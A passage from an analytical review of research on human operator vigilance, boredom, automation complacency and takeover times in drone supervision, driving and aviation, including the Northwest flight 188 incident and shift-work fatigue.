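The winner was a 19-year-old student with no military experience. She hardly spoke, and the room was silent. One of the others there slept for nearly half an hour. Cummings told Chu that the winner was "the person we'd like to clone for a boring, low-workload environment". Only she and one other person in the top eight described themselves as busy, although the system required her to work for less than four minutes in total.

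The man in second place, a 28-year-old with military experience, scored almost as well as the winner, though he spent about two hours of the session in a political debate with the woman next to him. He interrupted the debate about 42 times an hour to look at his display. Whenever he did, she turned to a project on her own laptop, and she was not among the top scorers.

Sources disagree on how long he was distracted. Hart gives 37 percent of the time. Mastracchio and colleagues give "almost one-third", and also state that four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time, though by Hart's figures only three were. They may have coded or ranked the sessions again for their article. Mkrtchyan and colleagues seem to have swapped two of Hart's figures by mistake, giving 45 percent distracted and 37 percent directed, with the same 18 percent for divided attention.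 By any of these figures, he paid much less attention to the mission than the winner did.

If he looked back 42 times an hour at even intervals, he looked once every 86 seconds. An event that occurred at a random moment and made no sound would then go unseen for 43 seconds on average and 86 at worst. These figures assume each look was instantaneous. If each one lasted 20 seconds, he would look away for 66 seconds at a time. Some events would occur while he was watching, and the average delay in seeing an event would drop to about 25 seconds.

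Uneven intervals make the average wait longer, because an event is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. If the gaps between brief looks have length g, the average wait is the mean of g² divided by twice the mean of g. Suppose half of his gaps lasted 20 seconds and half lasted 152. He would still look back 42 times an hour, but the average wait would rise from 43 seconds to 68. Hart reports the number of looks during the debate but not their spacing or length, so these figures are only rough estimates of the delay. They also assume that he immediately understood what he saw.

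A 43-second delay had little effect on his performance in a simulation where a vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. It could matter a great deal when a drone is watching a real house, because a person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 60 metres in that time, enough to get from the door to a car or round a corner.

Hart argues that the more distracted top performers succeeded because they switched between the mission and their other activities at the right times, and that distraction can help keep an operator alert. Mastracchio and colleagues similarly conclude that operators can manage distraction by switching efficiently. This describes the runner-up reasonably well, but Hart gives no count of looks for anyone else, including those who did badly, so it is unclear whether good performers switched more often or at better moments. The operators in sixth and seventh place were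 distracted for about 70 percent of the session and may have been lucky with four slow targets.

Across the whole sample, more distracted operators tended to perform worse. The group that did best at destroying hostile targets was distracted 41 percent of the time on average, compared with 56 percent for the group that did worst. Directed attention had a modest positive correlation (0.37) with combined search and destruction scores, which narrowly missed significance. The runner-up's result shows that a distracted operator can do well on this mission, but not that distraction helped him.

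### Why the inverted U remains untested

One of Hart's aims was to test the lower end of the Yerkes-Dodson curve, where performance should drop as workload falls. That required groups with different levels of utilization, but the operators filled their time until all three groups reached about 11 percent. Hart acknowledges this problem in the discussion of the results and neither confirms nor disconfirms the curve there. The conclusion of the thesis, however, claims that the curve "does not hold true for low workload", which the experiment cannot support.

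Hart compared these operators with 31 people in the earlier ten-minute experiment, whose utilization ranged from 30 to 70 percent. After converting both sets of scores to a common scale, Hart found that the long, quiet mission had produced both the best and the worst results. More than a third of its operators destroyed every hostile target, which nobody in the busier experiment managed. Five destroyed none, whereas everyone in the busier experiment destroyed at least one.

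The missions differed too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of workload. Operators had four hours to destroy at most two hostile targets in the quiet mission, but only ten minutes to destroy five in the busy one, so destroying every target was easier in the quiet mission. Operators there could also stop paying attention for an hour and still have time to recover, so good scores don't rule out a real loss of attention.

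Within the quiet mission, operators with higher utilization did better at search and destruction, which fits the rising left-hand side of an inverted U. This is weak support, though, because the operators chose how much to do. Those who did more may have cared more about the prize, understood the software better or enjoyed the task, and any of these could have improved their scores even if workload had no effect. Utilization is also an incomplete measure of workload because it leaves out the effort of watching.

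A proper test would hold people at different levels of activity, for instance by limiting the extra searches they could order, while keeping mission length and the number of targets the same. It would also need more people. Hart had about ten in each group and treated them as independent, although they sat in threes and influenced each other. For example, one trio argued about politics for two hours, while the winner's trio sat in near silence.

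Such a test would also help with a task Hart left for later work, building a model that predicts performance from boredom, switching and sudden rises in workload. The model could include the timing of the runner-up's looks, but it would also include the importance of what he missed and how long he needed to work out what had happened.

### Would other operators behave in the same way?

Mkrtchyan and colleagues ran a follow-up on the same software with nine MIT students, mainly to test sound alerts. Each student did two four-hour sessions, with six targets to find in each. The students again created extra work for themselves, reaching a utilization of 14.6 percent, about seven times what the system required.

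These students were distracted only 12 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent in Hart's experiment, and spent 64 percent of it in directed attention, compared with 34 percent. They were not especially prone to boredom, which may account for part of the difference. They also earned $400 for the two sessions, each had their own camera, and the rules did not allow phone calls. Any of these could have kept them facing the display. Hart's 44 percent is therefore a poor guide to how distracted a drone crew would be, and the Air Force's ban on other duties and personal devices makes the comparison even harder.

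The second session may be more informative about working crews, because professional operators use the same system for months or years. Directed attention was 58 percent, lower than in the first session. Several students said they now knew the system and no longer needed to watch it so closely to feel that the mission was going well. Lawrence Spinetta, a former commander of a Predator squadron, told Chu that crews might watch one suspected hiding place for days, weeks or even months. If familiarity reduces watching after a single four-hour session, its effect over a whole posting could be much larger. But crews might also learn with experience when they need to pay attention, and a study of nine students over two days cannot show which effect would be stronger.

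In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six professional pilots from Wing, a drone delivery company, supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth using the company's own interface. Each pilot did two one-hour trials, with about 25 to 30 drones in the air at a time in the first and 80 to 100 in the second. The drones flew themselves, while the pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and could pause the whole operation.

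Adams and colleagues estimated workload from the pilots' physical signals rather than from utilization. The pilots wore a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, glasses that tracked their eyes, a microphone, and bands that recorded muscle activity in their forearms. An algorithm combined the signals into a score from 0 to 100, with scores below 20 counted as underload and scores of 60 or above as overload. Workload generally stayed in the normal range between the two and did not differ significantly with the number of drones. The pilots also showed good awareness of the situation and spent most of their time looking at the air traffic display.

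Adams and colleagues conclude that these results "debunk" the theory that more drones make a pilot perform worse. Six pilots are too few to support that conclusion, since a moderate effect could easily go undetected. Every pilot also did the trial with more drones second, so practice could have offset some of the extra difficulty. In both this study and Hart's, the amount of work operators did was not closely tied to the demands the experimenters set, so the number of vehicles or prompts is a poor measure of how busy a person will be.

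The absence of underload in Wing's pilots is less reassuring because the experiment gave them good reason to keep looking at the display. Half of each hour was made up of periods with planned surprises: one approaching aircraft, then two at once, then a change in the weather. The experimenters also asked the pilots 30 sets of questions an hour, 12 about their workload and 18 about the situation, including which aircraft was behaving most erratically. Hart's operators had no such reason to watch for most of four hours, and a Reaper crew on a quiet night may have none for even longer.

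## How detection and reliance on automation change during a watch

Hart's operators had only four targets to find in four hours, too few to show how detection changes during a watch. *Target Acquisition with UAVS* (Gunn, Nelson and colleagues, 2002) used a simulated drone task closer to Mackworth's clock. Participants monitored a display for threat warnings. Each time they detected one, they had to find the target by hand, like a supervisor who suddenly has to take manual control. In the fuller version, published in 2005, participants detected fewer warnings as the 32.4-minute session went on. They rated their workload below the middle of the scale, so detection can decline even when people do not find the task especially hard.

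In a 2007 follow-up by Parsons and colleagues, participants who detected a threat could destroy it with the mouse, and the decline disappeared. Being able to act on a threat may help people stay alert, which would fit the opportunity-cost theory, since a task with a visible result is worth more attention. Action alone cannot explain the difference, though, because Gunn's participants also had something to do after each detection. Destroying a threat may have been more satisfying than searching for a target, or the two tasks may have differed in some other way.

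A drone crew would probably benefit less, because usually nothing happens after they identify the person at the door. An operator who enjoys firing might also report more doubtful signals, which would keep detections up but also increase false alarms.

### Two hours with four simulated aircraft

Future drone supervisors will probably have software that examines the images first and recommends an answer. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, tested how people use such advice over a long, dull session, and a fuller analysis followed in 2019. After about an hour of training, 131 psychology students supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours while software chose the routes. They had to respond to something about twice a minute, which is a low rate for a simulator but far higher than in a night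 spent watching one house.

Two image tasks had the highest priority, and each came up 60 times. In the counting task, the participant had to count the diamonds among 19 to 26 green shapes laid over a picture. The shapes were easy to tell apart. The software highlighted one of eight possible answers, and the participant could confirm it or choose another. In the tank task, friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in their proportions and gun barrel length. The software put red squares around the tanks it classified as enemies and recommended whether to authorize a strike. The participant had to confirm the recommendation or choose the opposite. If the participant did not respond, the image disappeared after 30 seconds in the counting task or 20 seconds in the tank task.

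For 67 of the students the advice was correct 86.7 percent of the time, and for the other 64 it was correct 60 percent of the time. The researchers chose levels on either side of 70 percent because an earlier review of 20 studies had found that an aid less reliable than that was worse than no aid. According to the dissertation *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, that threshold shifts with the distance of the targets, whether the aid tends to miss things or raise false alarms, and whether the soldier has to find a vehicle or identify its type. The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show whether the 60 percent aid did any harm.

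### Accuracy and neglect in each quarter of an hour

The researchers divided the session into eight 15-minute blocks and compared each later block with the first. The table shows the change in accuracy in standard deviations. By convention, a change of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| Minutes | Counting, 86.7% aid | Counting, 60% aid | Tanks, 86.7% aid | Tanks, 60% aid |
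|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–30 | −0.49* | −0.95* | −0.79* | −0.29 |
| 30–45 | +0.37* | −0.28 | −0.01 | +0.05 |
| 45–60 | −0.81* | −1.05* | −0.09 | −0.62* |
| 60–75 | −0.07 | −0.40* | −0.47* | −0.53* |
| 75–90 | +0.20 | −0.10 | −1.02* | −1.04* |
| 90–105 | +0.18 | −0.39* | −0.37 | −1.99* |
| 105–120 | +0.28* | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.17 |

Accuracy declined most clearly in the tank task with poor advice. It held steady for 45 minutes, then fell over the next hour to two standard deviations below its starting level. The average change in the second hour was −0.85 for tanks with poor advice and −0.44 for tanks with good advice. For counting, it was −0.20 with poor advice and +0.15 with good advice. Losses were larger when the discrimination was harder and when the aid was less reliable.

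In the group given poor advice, performance on the tank task also began to decline much later than in most laboratory watches. The researchers suggest that the workload was low but still enough to use up mental resources slowly, and that drone surveillance may be less vulnerable to decline than laboratory watches over short periods. The evidence for the second suggestion comes mainly from the group with poor advice, because the group with good advice did markedly worse on tanks in the second block and then recovered.

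Some of the fluctuations in performance may have come from the images. Each block contained only seven to nine images of each type, so a single mistake changed a participant's score for the block by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of the advice also varied a little between blocks. Counting got worse in both groups in the second and fourth blocks, then improved, which looks more like two batches of difficult images than intermittent lapses of attention. Difficult images could also explain why both groups' scores on the tank images fell by about one standard deviation between 75 and 90 minutes. They less easily explain the low point at 90 to 105 minutes, since only one group reached it, though the 60 percent aid might have given unusually bad advice in that block.

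Everyone's performance was back at its starting level in the last 15 minutes. Participants could follow the aircraft on the map and see that the routes were nearly complete, and people often make an extra effort when they know the end is near. If that explains the recovery, they could still tell the tanks apart an hour and a half into the session but had stopped using that ability fully. A crew on a 12-hour shift also knows when relief is due, but most of the watch comes before the final hour.

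Participants also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes, although the trend was irregular. Time on task had a larger effect on this neglect in the tank task (partial eta squared of 0.127) than in the counting task (0.035). Partial eta squared is roughly the share of variation associated with time once the other factors are accounted for. The reliability of the advice made no difference. Neglect is perhaps the experiment's closest measure to missing someone at a door, because the participant never looked at the image.

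### Tired operators agreed with the aid less

Theories based on saving effort predict that people rely on automation more as they tire. Neubauer and colleagues found some evidence for this in a 2012 driving-simulator study, in which fatigued drivers were more likely to switch on automated driving. The students' self-rated engagement with the task fell by 1.31 standard deviations over the two hours, while their distress stayed the same, a pattern typical of passive fatigue. If the theories were right, the students should have confirmed more and more of the software's recommendations.

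Wohleber and colleagues found that reliance on the software in the tank task decreased with time at both levels of reliability, but decreased less when the software was more reliable. Participants at first agreed with it more often than its accuracy justified, but by the end they agreed too rarely. Agreement in the counting task had no clear trend. How engaged or distressed participants felt afterwards did not predict how often they had agreed with the software in the second hour.

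The researchers tentatively suggest that people treat judging the software's advice as an extra task, so when they are tired, they drop it and look only at the picture. This would save some effort, but it makes little sense, because confirming every recommendation without looking would be even easier and would be right 86.7 percent of the time.

The form of the task may partly explain this. A driver who switches on automation no longer has to steer, but a participant in the tank task had to click one of two options whether or not they followed the aid's advice, so rejecting it took no more effort than accepting it. A participant who had stopped caring could click at random and would then agree with the aid half the time.

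Participants may also have come to distrust the aid. Over the session, the 60 percent aid gave about 24 wrong tank recommendations and the 86.7 percent aid about 8. A participant who misjudges the tanks will also think the aid is wrong when it is right. Someone who judges 70 percent of the images correctly by eye, and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the 86.7 percent aid, will disagree with it on about 35 percent of the images, although it is wrong on only 13 percent. As the participant's own judgment gets worse, the aid will seem to get worse too. Nobody has tested this explanation on these data, but it would account for falling agreement even with good advice.

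### Agreeing is different from failing to check

An operator's checking should be judged by whether they accept the aid's correct advice and reject its wrong advice, not by how often they agree with it. A perfect operator would agree with the 86.7 percent aid 86.7 percent of the time and with the 60 percent aid 60 percent of the time.

In a task with two options, such as the tank task, agreement and accuracy together reveal this. Let r be the share of advice that is correct, a the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and b the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. Then

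agreement = ra + (1 − r)b

accuracy = ra + (1 − r)(1 − b)

Adding the two equations gives a, and subtracting them gives b:

a = (agreement + accuracy − 1 + r) / 2r

b = ½ + (agreement − accuracy) / 2(1 − r)

These invented figures, for an aid that is right 60 percent of the time, show how the same fall in accuracy can have different causes:

| Operator's behaviour | Accepts correct advice | Accepts wrong advice | Agreement | Accuracy |
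|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 95% | 45% | 75% | 79% |
| Later, checking less and following the aid | 98% | 75% | 89% | 69% |
| Later, ignoring the aid and judging by a tired eye | 69% | 31% | 54% | 69% |
| Later, guessing on one image in three | 80% | 47% | 67% | 69% |

Only the operator who checks less and follows the aid comes to agree with it more often. The students' agreement and accuracy on the tanks both fell for much of the second hour, which fits ignoring the aid or guessing better than it fits blind trust. In the last block, accuracy returned to its starting level while agreement stayed low. By the formulas, the students were then accepting less of both the wrong and the correct advice than at the start, and the effects on accuracy cancelled out. The researchers note that agreement and accuracy did not follow the same course over time, and that their measure does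 not show how the students reached a decision.

A better experiment would record what people look at before they decide, as researchers in Berlin did in 2011 with 32 engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system. An alarm announced each fault, and the software proposed a diagnosis. The readings needed to verify the diagnosis stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds, so the researchers could count how many of the relevant readings each student had opened before ordering a repair. Every student worked one session during the day and one between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Near the end of the second session, the software gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time.

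When they were short of sleep, students checked the software more carefully and were less likely to follow its bad advice. However, they did worse on their secondary tasks and had more trouble going back to working without the software. As in the tank task, tiredness did not make people trust the software more. The result is a poor guide to a quiet watch, though, because the alarm signalled when the students needed to be attentive, and the researchers had explicitly warned them to verify the diagnoses.

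### How people become complacent

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that it depends mainly on attention. It appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. They attend to the manual tasks because the automated one seems to run without them. Both experts and beginners do this, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

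The review connects complacency with automation bias, in which an imperfect aid leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the aid did not tell them to (an error of omission). Training and instructions do not prevent this bias. It affects teams as well as individuals, so a second crew member will not necessarily catch the aid's mistake.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues associate incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. They also study what happens the first time an aid fails after a long run of correct performance. On a drone, the software might mark a farmer as an armed man, or it might fail to mark an armed man. An incorrect mark gives the operator a box on the screen to examine, but when a mark is missing, nothing draws attention to the picture,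 and only an operator who was already watching will notice the man. The tank task always presented an image with a recommendation, so it provides little evidence about missing advice, which is the greater danger during a quiet watch.

Complacency is worse when an automated system's reliability is constant, because people have little reason to keep checking it. In experiments from 1993 onwards, people who were busy with manual tasks caught fewer automation failures when reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces this effect with a simple learning network, along with the basic decline in monitoring and the improvement that comes from handing control back to the person at intervals. The network has no attitudes or motives, so complacency may come from ordinary learning and need not be a character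 flaw. But the modellers knew the results beforehand, so the match is only modest support for that view.

The theory's prediction is less clear for a Reaper crew on a quiet night, who have hardly any manual work to compete with the monitoring. If complacency requires several tasks at once, they should be fairly safe from it, and their lapses would need another explanation, such as boredom or passive fatigue. Someone supervising ten aircraft, one of which needs attention while the others fly themselves, is much closer to the conditions in which researchers have found complacency. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2026), a US Army report, is also about busy operators. Findings about reliance during busy periods should not be assumed to apply to quiet ones, or the reverse.

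### When it makes sense to check less

An operator who checks a reliable aid less often than an unreliable one is behaving sensibly. Alberdi (2009) argues that effects researchers attribute to complacency may often come from how people make decisions under uncertainty. In that account, how someone uses an aid depends on the particular case, their own skill and the design of the software. Researchers who call an operator complacent need to give reasons to think that more checking would have been better.

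Suppose the aid is wrong with probability p, a check catches an error with probability q, an uncaught error costs L, and the check itself costs c. If checking never leads the operator to overturn correct advice, it is worthwhile when

pqL > c

If a check takes 10 seconds, catches 80 percent of the aid's errors and saves five minutes of extra work for each error caught, it is worth making when the aid is wrong 13.3 percent of the time, because it saves an average of 32 seconds. If the aid is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the check saves an average of 2.4 seconds, which is less time than it takes. Where an uncaught error could kill the wrong person, the harm is so great that almost any useful check is justified.

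The condition fails when the operator's own judgement is poor. In the tank task, a person who judged 75 percent of the images correctly by eye would score 75 percent by always following that judgement, but 86.7 percent by confirming everything the better aid reported. More checking would help only if they could tell when their own judgement was more trustworthy than the software's. Total accuracy also weights all mistakes equally, although authorizing a strike on a friendly tank may be far worse than sparing an enemy one.

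Checking can also reveal that the aid's reliability has changed, a benefit the formula leaves out. For example, an operator might check one recommendation in 20 at random from software that is normally wrong 1 percent of the time. If snow raises the error rate to 20 percent, the operator will on average go through 100 recommendations before finding the first mistake, and will have let 19 others pass, even if every check catches any error present. At one recommendation every half hour, that would take 50 hours, or more than four 12-hour shifts.

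## How quickly an idle operator can take over

Operators have good reason to look away from software that rarely fails, but when it does fail, they have a minute or less to act. Responding in time takes several steps, and quiet hours slow some of them more than others.

### From the event to the command

If a drone starts to drift towards closed airspace, the operator must notice the drift or an alert, look at the right display, work out what has happened, choose an action and send a command over the link. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) divides a driver's response into similar steps, in which the driver perceives a signal, processes it, chooses a response, gets hands and feet back on the controls, and acts.

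Boredom mainly delays the moment when an operator notices an event. A bored operator who is reading email looks back only now and then, so she won't notice a silent event until her next look. She may also need a moment to put down what she is holding. Once she is paying attention again, there is no obvious reason for boredom alone to slow her thinking.

Passive fatigue may slow an idle operator even when the signal is obvious. *Active and passive fatigue states* (Desmond and Hancock, 2001) distinguished it from active fatigue, which comes from constant adjustment, such as steering in gusty wind. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) attributes passive fatigue to low arousal. In this account, a brain system that regulates alertness responds to a task's demands and rewards, and attention spreads to other things when watching no longer seems worth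 the effort.

In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, people monitored an automated car in a simulator. Their pupils shrank as the session went on, which suggests falling arousal, and their minds wandered more by the end. They also tended to react more slowly when asked to pick out unusual sounds, so an alarm might not fully make up for passive fatigue.

Passive fatigue can also lead to sleepiness. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) note that fatigue often lowers arousal, and that prolonged low arousal can turn into drowsiness.

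Lost situation awareness lengthens diagnosis, because an operator who has not followed the fuel, weather and earlier route changes must piece them together while time runs out. She may also choose the wrong action, since different faults can produce the same reading. None of these conditions affects the delay in the link. Matching each condition to a step is partly guesswork, though, because many experiments record only the total time.

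### A minute to act

The time budget is the time between an event and the last moment a response can still work. In this invented example, the drone will enter closed airspace unless a command reaches it within 60 seconds. The attentive operator glances at the relevant display every 20 seconds and the idle one every two minutes, so on average the attentive operator sees a silent event after 10 seconds and the idle one after 60. All times in the table are in seconds.

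| Step | Attentive, alarm | Attentive, silent | Idle, alarm | Idle, silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 | 10 | 4 | 60 |
| Look at the right display | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Work out what has happened | 15 | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| Choose an action | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Send the command | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 28 | 35 | 64 | 120 |

The alarm saves the idle operator 56 seconds, but she is still 4 seconds late because she needs 45 seconds to understand the problem. The attentive operator has 25 seconds to spare without any alarm. Unlike a plain tone, an alert that named the aircraft and showed where it would cross the boundary might cut the idle operator's diagnosis to 25 seconds, and she would then finish in 44 seconds.

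If the idle operator had 90 seconds to take over, an alarm would let her do so with time to spare. Without an alarm, she would be in time only if she happened to look within the first 30 seconds, which would happen in one event out of four.

Liang and colleagues report that drivers' takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, so allowing only the average time leaves some drivers with too little. They recommend predicting how long a driver will need and adding a buffer. However, drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it.

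### An emergency after half an hour of watching

*Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) examined how people cope with an emergency after a period of monitoring. In a preliminary experiment, 108 students spent 10, 30 or 50 minutes in a driving simulator. One group steered through gusts of wind, another drove normally, and a third watched for signs of failure while the car drove itself. The third group reported the lowest workload and the largest loss of engagement, a measure that combines energy, interest and concentration.

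In the main experiment, another 168 students spent 10 or 30 minutes in one of the same three conditions, with 28 students in each of the six groups. The wind then stopped, the automation switched off, and everyone drove by hand on a straight road. About two and a half minutes later, a parked van pulled out in front of them.

Students who had been watching the automation took an average of 1.38 seconds to brake, compared with 1.22 seconds for those who had driven normally and 1.16 seconds for those who had steered through the wind. Most of the students hit the van, including everyone who had watched the automation for 30 minutes.

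A delay of 0.16 seconds is small, though a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 4.4 metres in that time. The direction of the effect matters more for theories of vigilance than its size. The students who had been watching responded slowest, which counts against the idea that quiet watching saves up attention for later. The result fits both Young and Stanton's idea that attention shrinks when a task demands little and the view that monitoring uses up mental resources. Saxby and colleagues lean towards a third explanation, that people put too little effort into tasks that seem easy, but they acknowledge that their experiment cannot settle which explanation is right.

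The students who had watched the automation did not seem to have given up, since they reported as much focus on the task as those who had driven normally. They also kept to their lane more steadily than the students who had faced the wind, so checking only their steering would have given no cause for concern.

The experiment measured an after-effect of monitoring more than the takeover, because the students had already been driving by hand for over two minutes when the van appeared. The braking average also leaves out 11 people who never braked. A drone operator who has to act as soon as the automation fails could do worse than these students, since she would have no time to settle back into the task.

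### Why takeover times vary so much

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, with 4,556 participants, nearly all in simulators. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. The table shows how the average changed when experimenters varied one condition and kept the others the same. An asterisk marks results based on five or fewer studies.

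| Condition | Change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task* | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s |
| Any alert instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |
| Vibration instead of a visual alert alone* | −1.41 s |
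| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |

A slow takeover does not always mean that the driver is impaired, because people take longer when they have more time. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Takeover time therefore depends on when drivers choose to act as well as how quickly they can. The benefit of practice is more worrying for drone work, because a crew may face a particular emergency only once in a career, while a participant who takes over twice in an afternoon is a second faster the second time.

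Estimates of how much an alert shortens take-over time differ widely. The reduction of 0.58 seconds is about a fifth of the overall average, whereas *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, puts the reduction at 64.7 percent. The larger estimate comes from a regression across studies, which may differ in other ways too. The smaller one is probably more reliable because it comes from comparisons within the same experiments.

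Simulators may also exaggerate the delay. Liang and colleagues calculated an average delay of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars.

The meta-analysis provides little evidence about long quiet periods. Zhang and colleagues thought the duration of automated driving and the driver's drowsiness were both likely to matter, but left them out because many studies did not record them. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* (2025), a literature review, lists the duration of automated driving among the influences on drowsiness and later takeovers, but notes that researchers have not yet explained how drowsiness affects a takeover.

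### Northwest Airlines flight 188

On 21 October 2009, an Airbus A320 with 144 passengers flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet while its two pilots talked about work schedules, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Aviation Investigation Final Report*.

At 18:57 a controller told the crew to change radio frequency, and the first officer read the new one back correctly. He probably began to dial it in but never finished. The captain was likely out of the cockpit at the time, and dinner had just arrived. When the captain came back, the two pilots began discussing a new scheduling system and opened their laptops, which the airline prohibited on the flight deck. They had no radio contact with controllers for about 1 hour and 17 minutes.

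The airline's dispatchers sent the first of several text messages at about 19:32. Each made a green label flash on a shared screen for 30 seconds and then stay lit. As the aircraft neared Minneapolis, at least nine more messages about its position appeared on the displays. At about 20:01 it passed the last point in its programmed route, and the autopilot held its heading. The pilots noticed none of this. Investigators recreated the flight in a simulator and confirmed that none of the visual alerts came with a sound.

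The pilots recalled that their first hint of trouble was a call from a flight attendant asking when they would land. The captain saw that his flight plan display was empty, then found Duluth to his left and Eau Claire to his right on the navigation display. At 20:12:46 the first officer radioed, but on a Winnipeg frequency. The controller there redirected him, and he reached Minneapolis 80 seconds after his first call. Cabin crew put the flight attendant's call at about 20:15, after the first officer's first radio call, so nobody can calculate how quickly the pilots responded to it.

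Nearly all of the delay seems to have come before the pilots noticed a problem. By their account, they understood it soon after they looked, then lost a little over a minute to the wrong frequency. An audible alert with the first text message might have got their attention about 40 minutes earlier. Delta, which was merging with Northwest, later said it would let dispatchers add a sound to certain messages. But the pilots also failed to answer voice calls on the emergency frequency, and the NTSB could not determine whether they had turned the volume down, were distracted or were out of range.

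The case is weaker evidence about fatigue. Both pilots had had two days off before the trip, said they felt rested and denied having slept during the flight. The cockpit recorder kept only 30 minutes of sound, starting on the final approach, so it could not confirm their account. The NTSB blamed distraction by conversation and other activities unrelated to the flight, and did not mention boredom. A quiet cruise gave the pilots a chance to become absorbed in something else, but they may have been interested in their conversation rather than bored.

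Air traffic controllers were also slow to react, and almost half an hour passed before one identified the aircraft as out of contact. Controllers lost touch with airliners as often as several times a shift and usually regained contact quickly, which the NTSB thought had probably made them complacent.

### From cars and airliners to drones

The driving studies are most useful for the early steps of a drone operator's response. She would probably notice a sound or vibration sooner than a silent message, and holding a phone would probably slow her down. Half an hour of monitoring may be enough to slow her reactions, although the effect could be much larger or smaller in a ground control station than in a car.

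Driver takeover times are a poor guide to how long an operator needs to diagnose a problem. Liang and colleagues measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. Braking is a reasonable first response to many road hazards, so a driver can begin before understanding the whole situation. They cite research in which drivers given seven seconds, a common time budget in experiments, could take over but had poor awareness of the situation. From a set of studies that recommended time budgets, they calculated that drivers needed about 2.65 seconds to take over and a further 6 to complete the response safely. A drone operator has no first response as widely useful as braking. Turning the aircraft round could keep it out of closed airspace, for example, but would not restart a failed engine.

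Driving and drone monitoring also allow different amounts of time to respond. A delay of 0.16 seconds can matter to a driver braking for a van, but it would make no difference to a drone operator with a minute to spare. If passive fatigue slowed diagnosis by the same 13 percent, a 15-second diagnosis would take about 17 seconds. But braking times do not show how fatigue affects reasoning about an unfamiliar fault, where an operator might lose far more time or settle on the wrong explanation.

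Very little direct evidence exists on how drone crews handle an emergency after many quiet hours. Saxby and colleagues say only that their findings "may generalize" to remotely piloted vehicles. Hart's four-hour averages cannot show whether the volunteers slowed down after longer quiet intervals, and Wing's pilots faced unexpected events in busy one-hour trials. A more direct test would give trained crews either a quiet or a moderately busy shift of six hours or more, followed by the same unexpected fault. Researchers could measure noticing and diagnosis separately by using eye tracking to time the first look at the relevant display and asking the crew to call out the fault once they had identified it.

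## Shift work, night duty and fatigue in remotely piloted aircraft crews

An operator six hours into a quiet shift has also been awake six hours longer and has reached a different point in her daily rhythm. Changing crews lets a drone stay up, but someone still has to work from midnight to morning. A 2005 US Department of Defense plan suggested that drones would avoid such problems, claiming that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance" because a fresh crew could always take over on the ground. *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations* (Thompson, Lopez and colleagues, 2006), a study of Predator crews at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, quotes that plan. By then the squadron had been operating around the clock for more than three years.

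### Time on task, time awake and the body clock

The effects of time on task can begin within minutes, but a break or even a telephone call can relieve them without sleep, as in Mackworth's experiments.

Time awake reduces alertness more slowly, and only sleep reverses the effect. The decline starts when a person wakes up and continues until they sleep again. Lost sleep also adds up over several days. Thompson and colleagues cite research in which a week of sleeping 4.5 hours a day left people nearly as sleepy as not sleeping at all.

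The body clock raises and lowers alertness over about 24 hours, with a low point in the early morning. Light helps to set the clock, so it doesn't simply follow the work schedule, and most night workers' clocks adjust only partly. An operator who drives home in the morning sun gets a signal that the day is beginning, then has to sleep while her body clock is promoting wakefulness. If she sleeps badly, she starts the next night already tired.

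A study can separate the three causes by comparing people who differ in only one of them. The operators in this invented example all slept equally well and were used to sleeping at night.

| Operator | Woke | Began watch | Tested | Hours on watch | Hours awake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20:30 | 22:30 | 04:30 | 6 | 8 |
| Ben | 20:30 | 03:30 | 04:30 | 1 | 8 |
| Carla | 14:30 | 22:30 | 04:30 | 6 | 14 |
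| Dev | 10:30 | 12:30 | 18:30 | 6 | 8 |

If Ana does worse than Ben, the likely cause is time on task. If Carla does worse than Ana, the likely cause is time awake, and if Ana does worse than Dev, it is likely the body clock. A real study would need many people in each position. It would also need to check their body clocks, because 04:30 may not be the low point for someone who has worked nights for a month.

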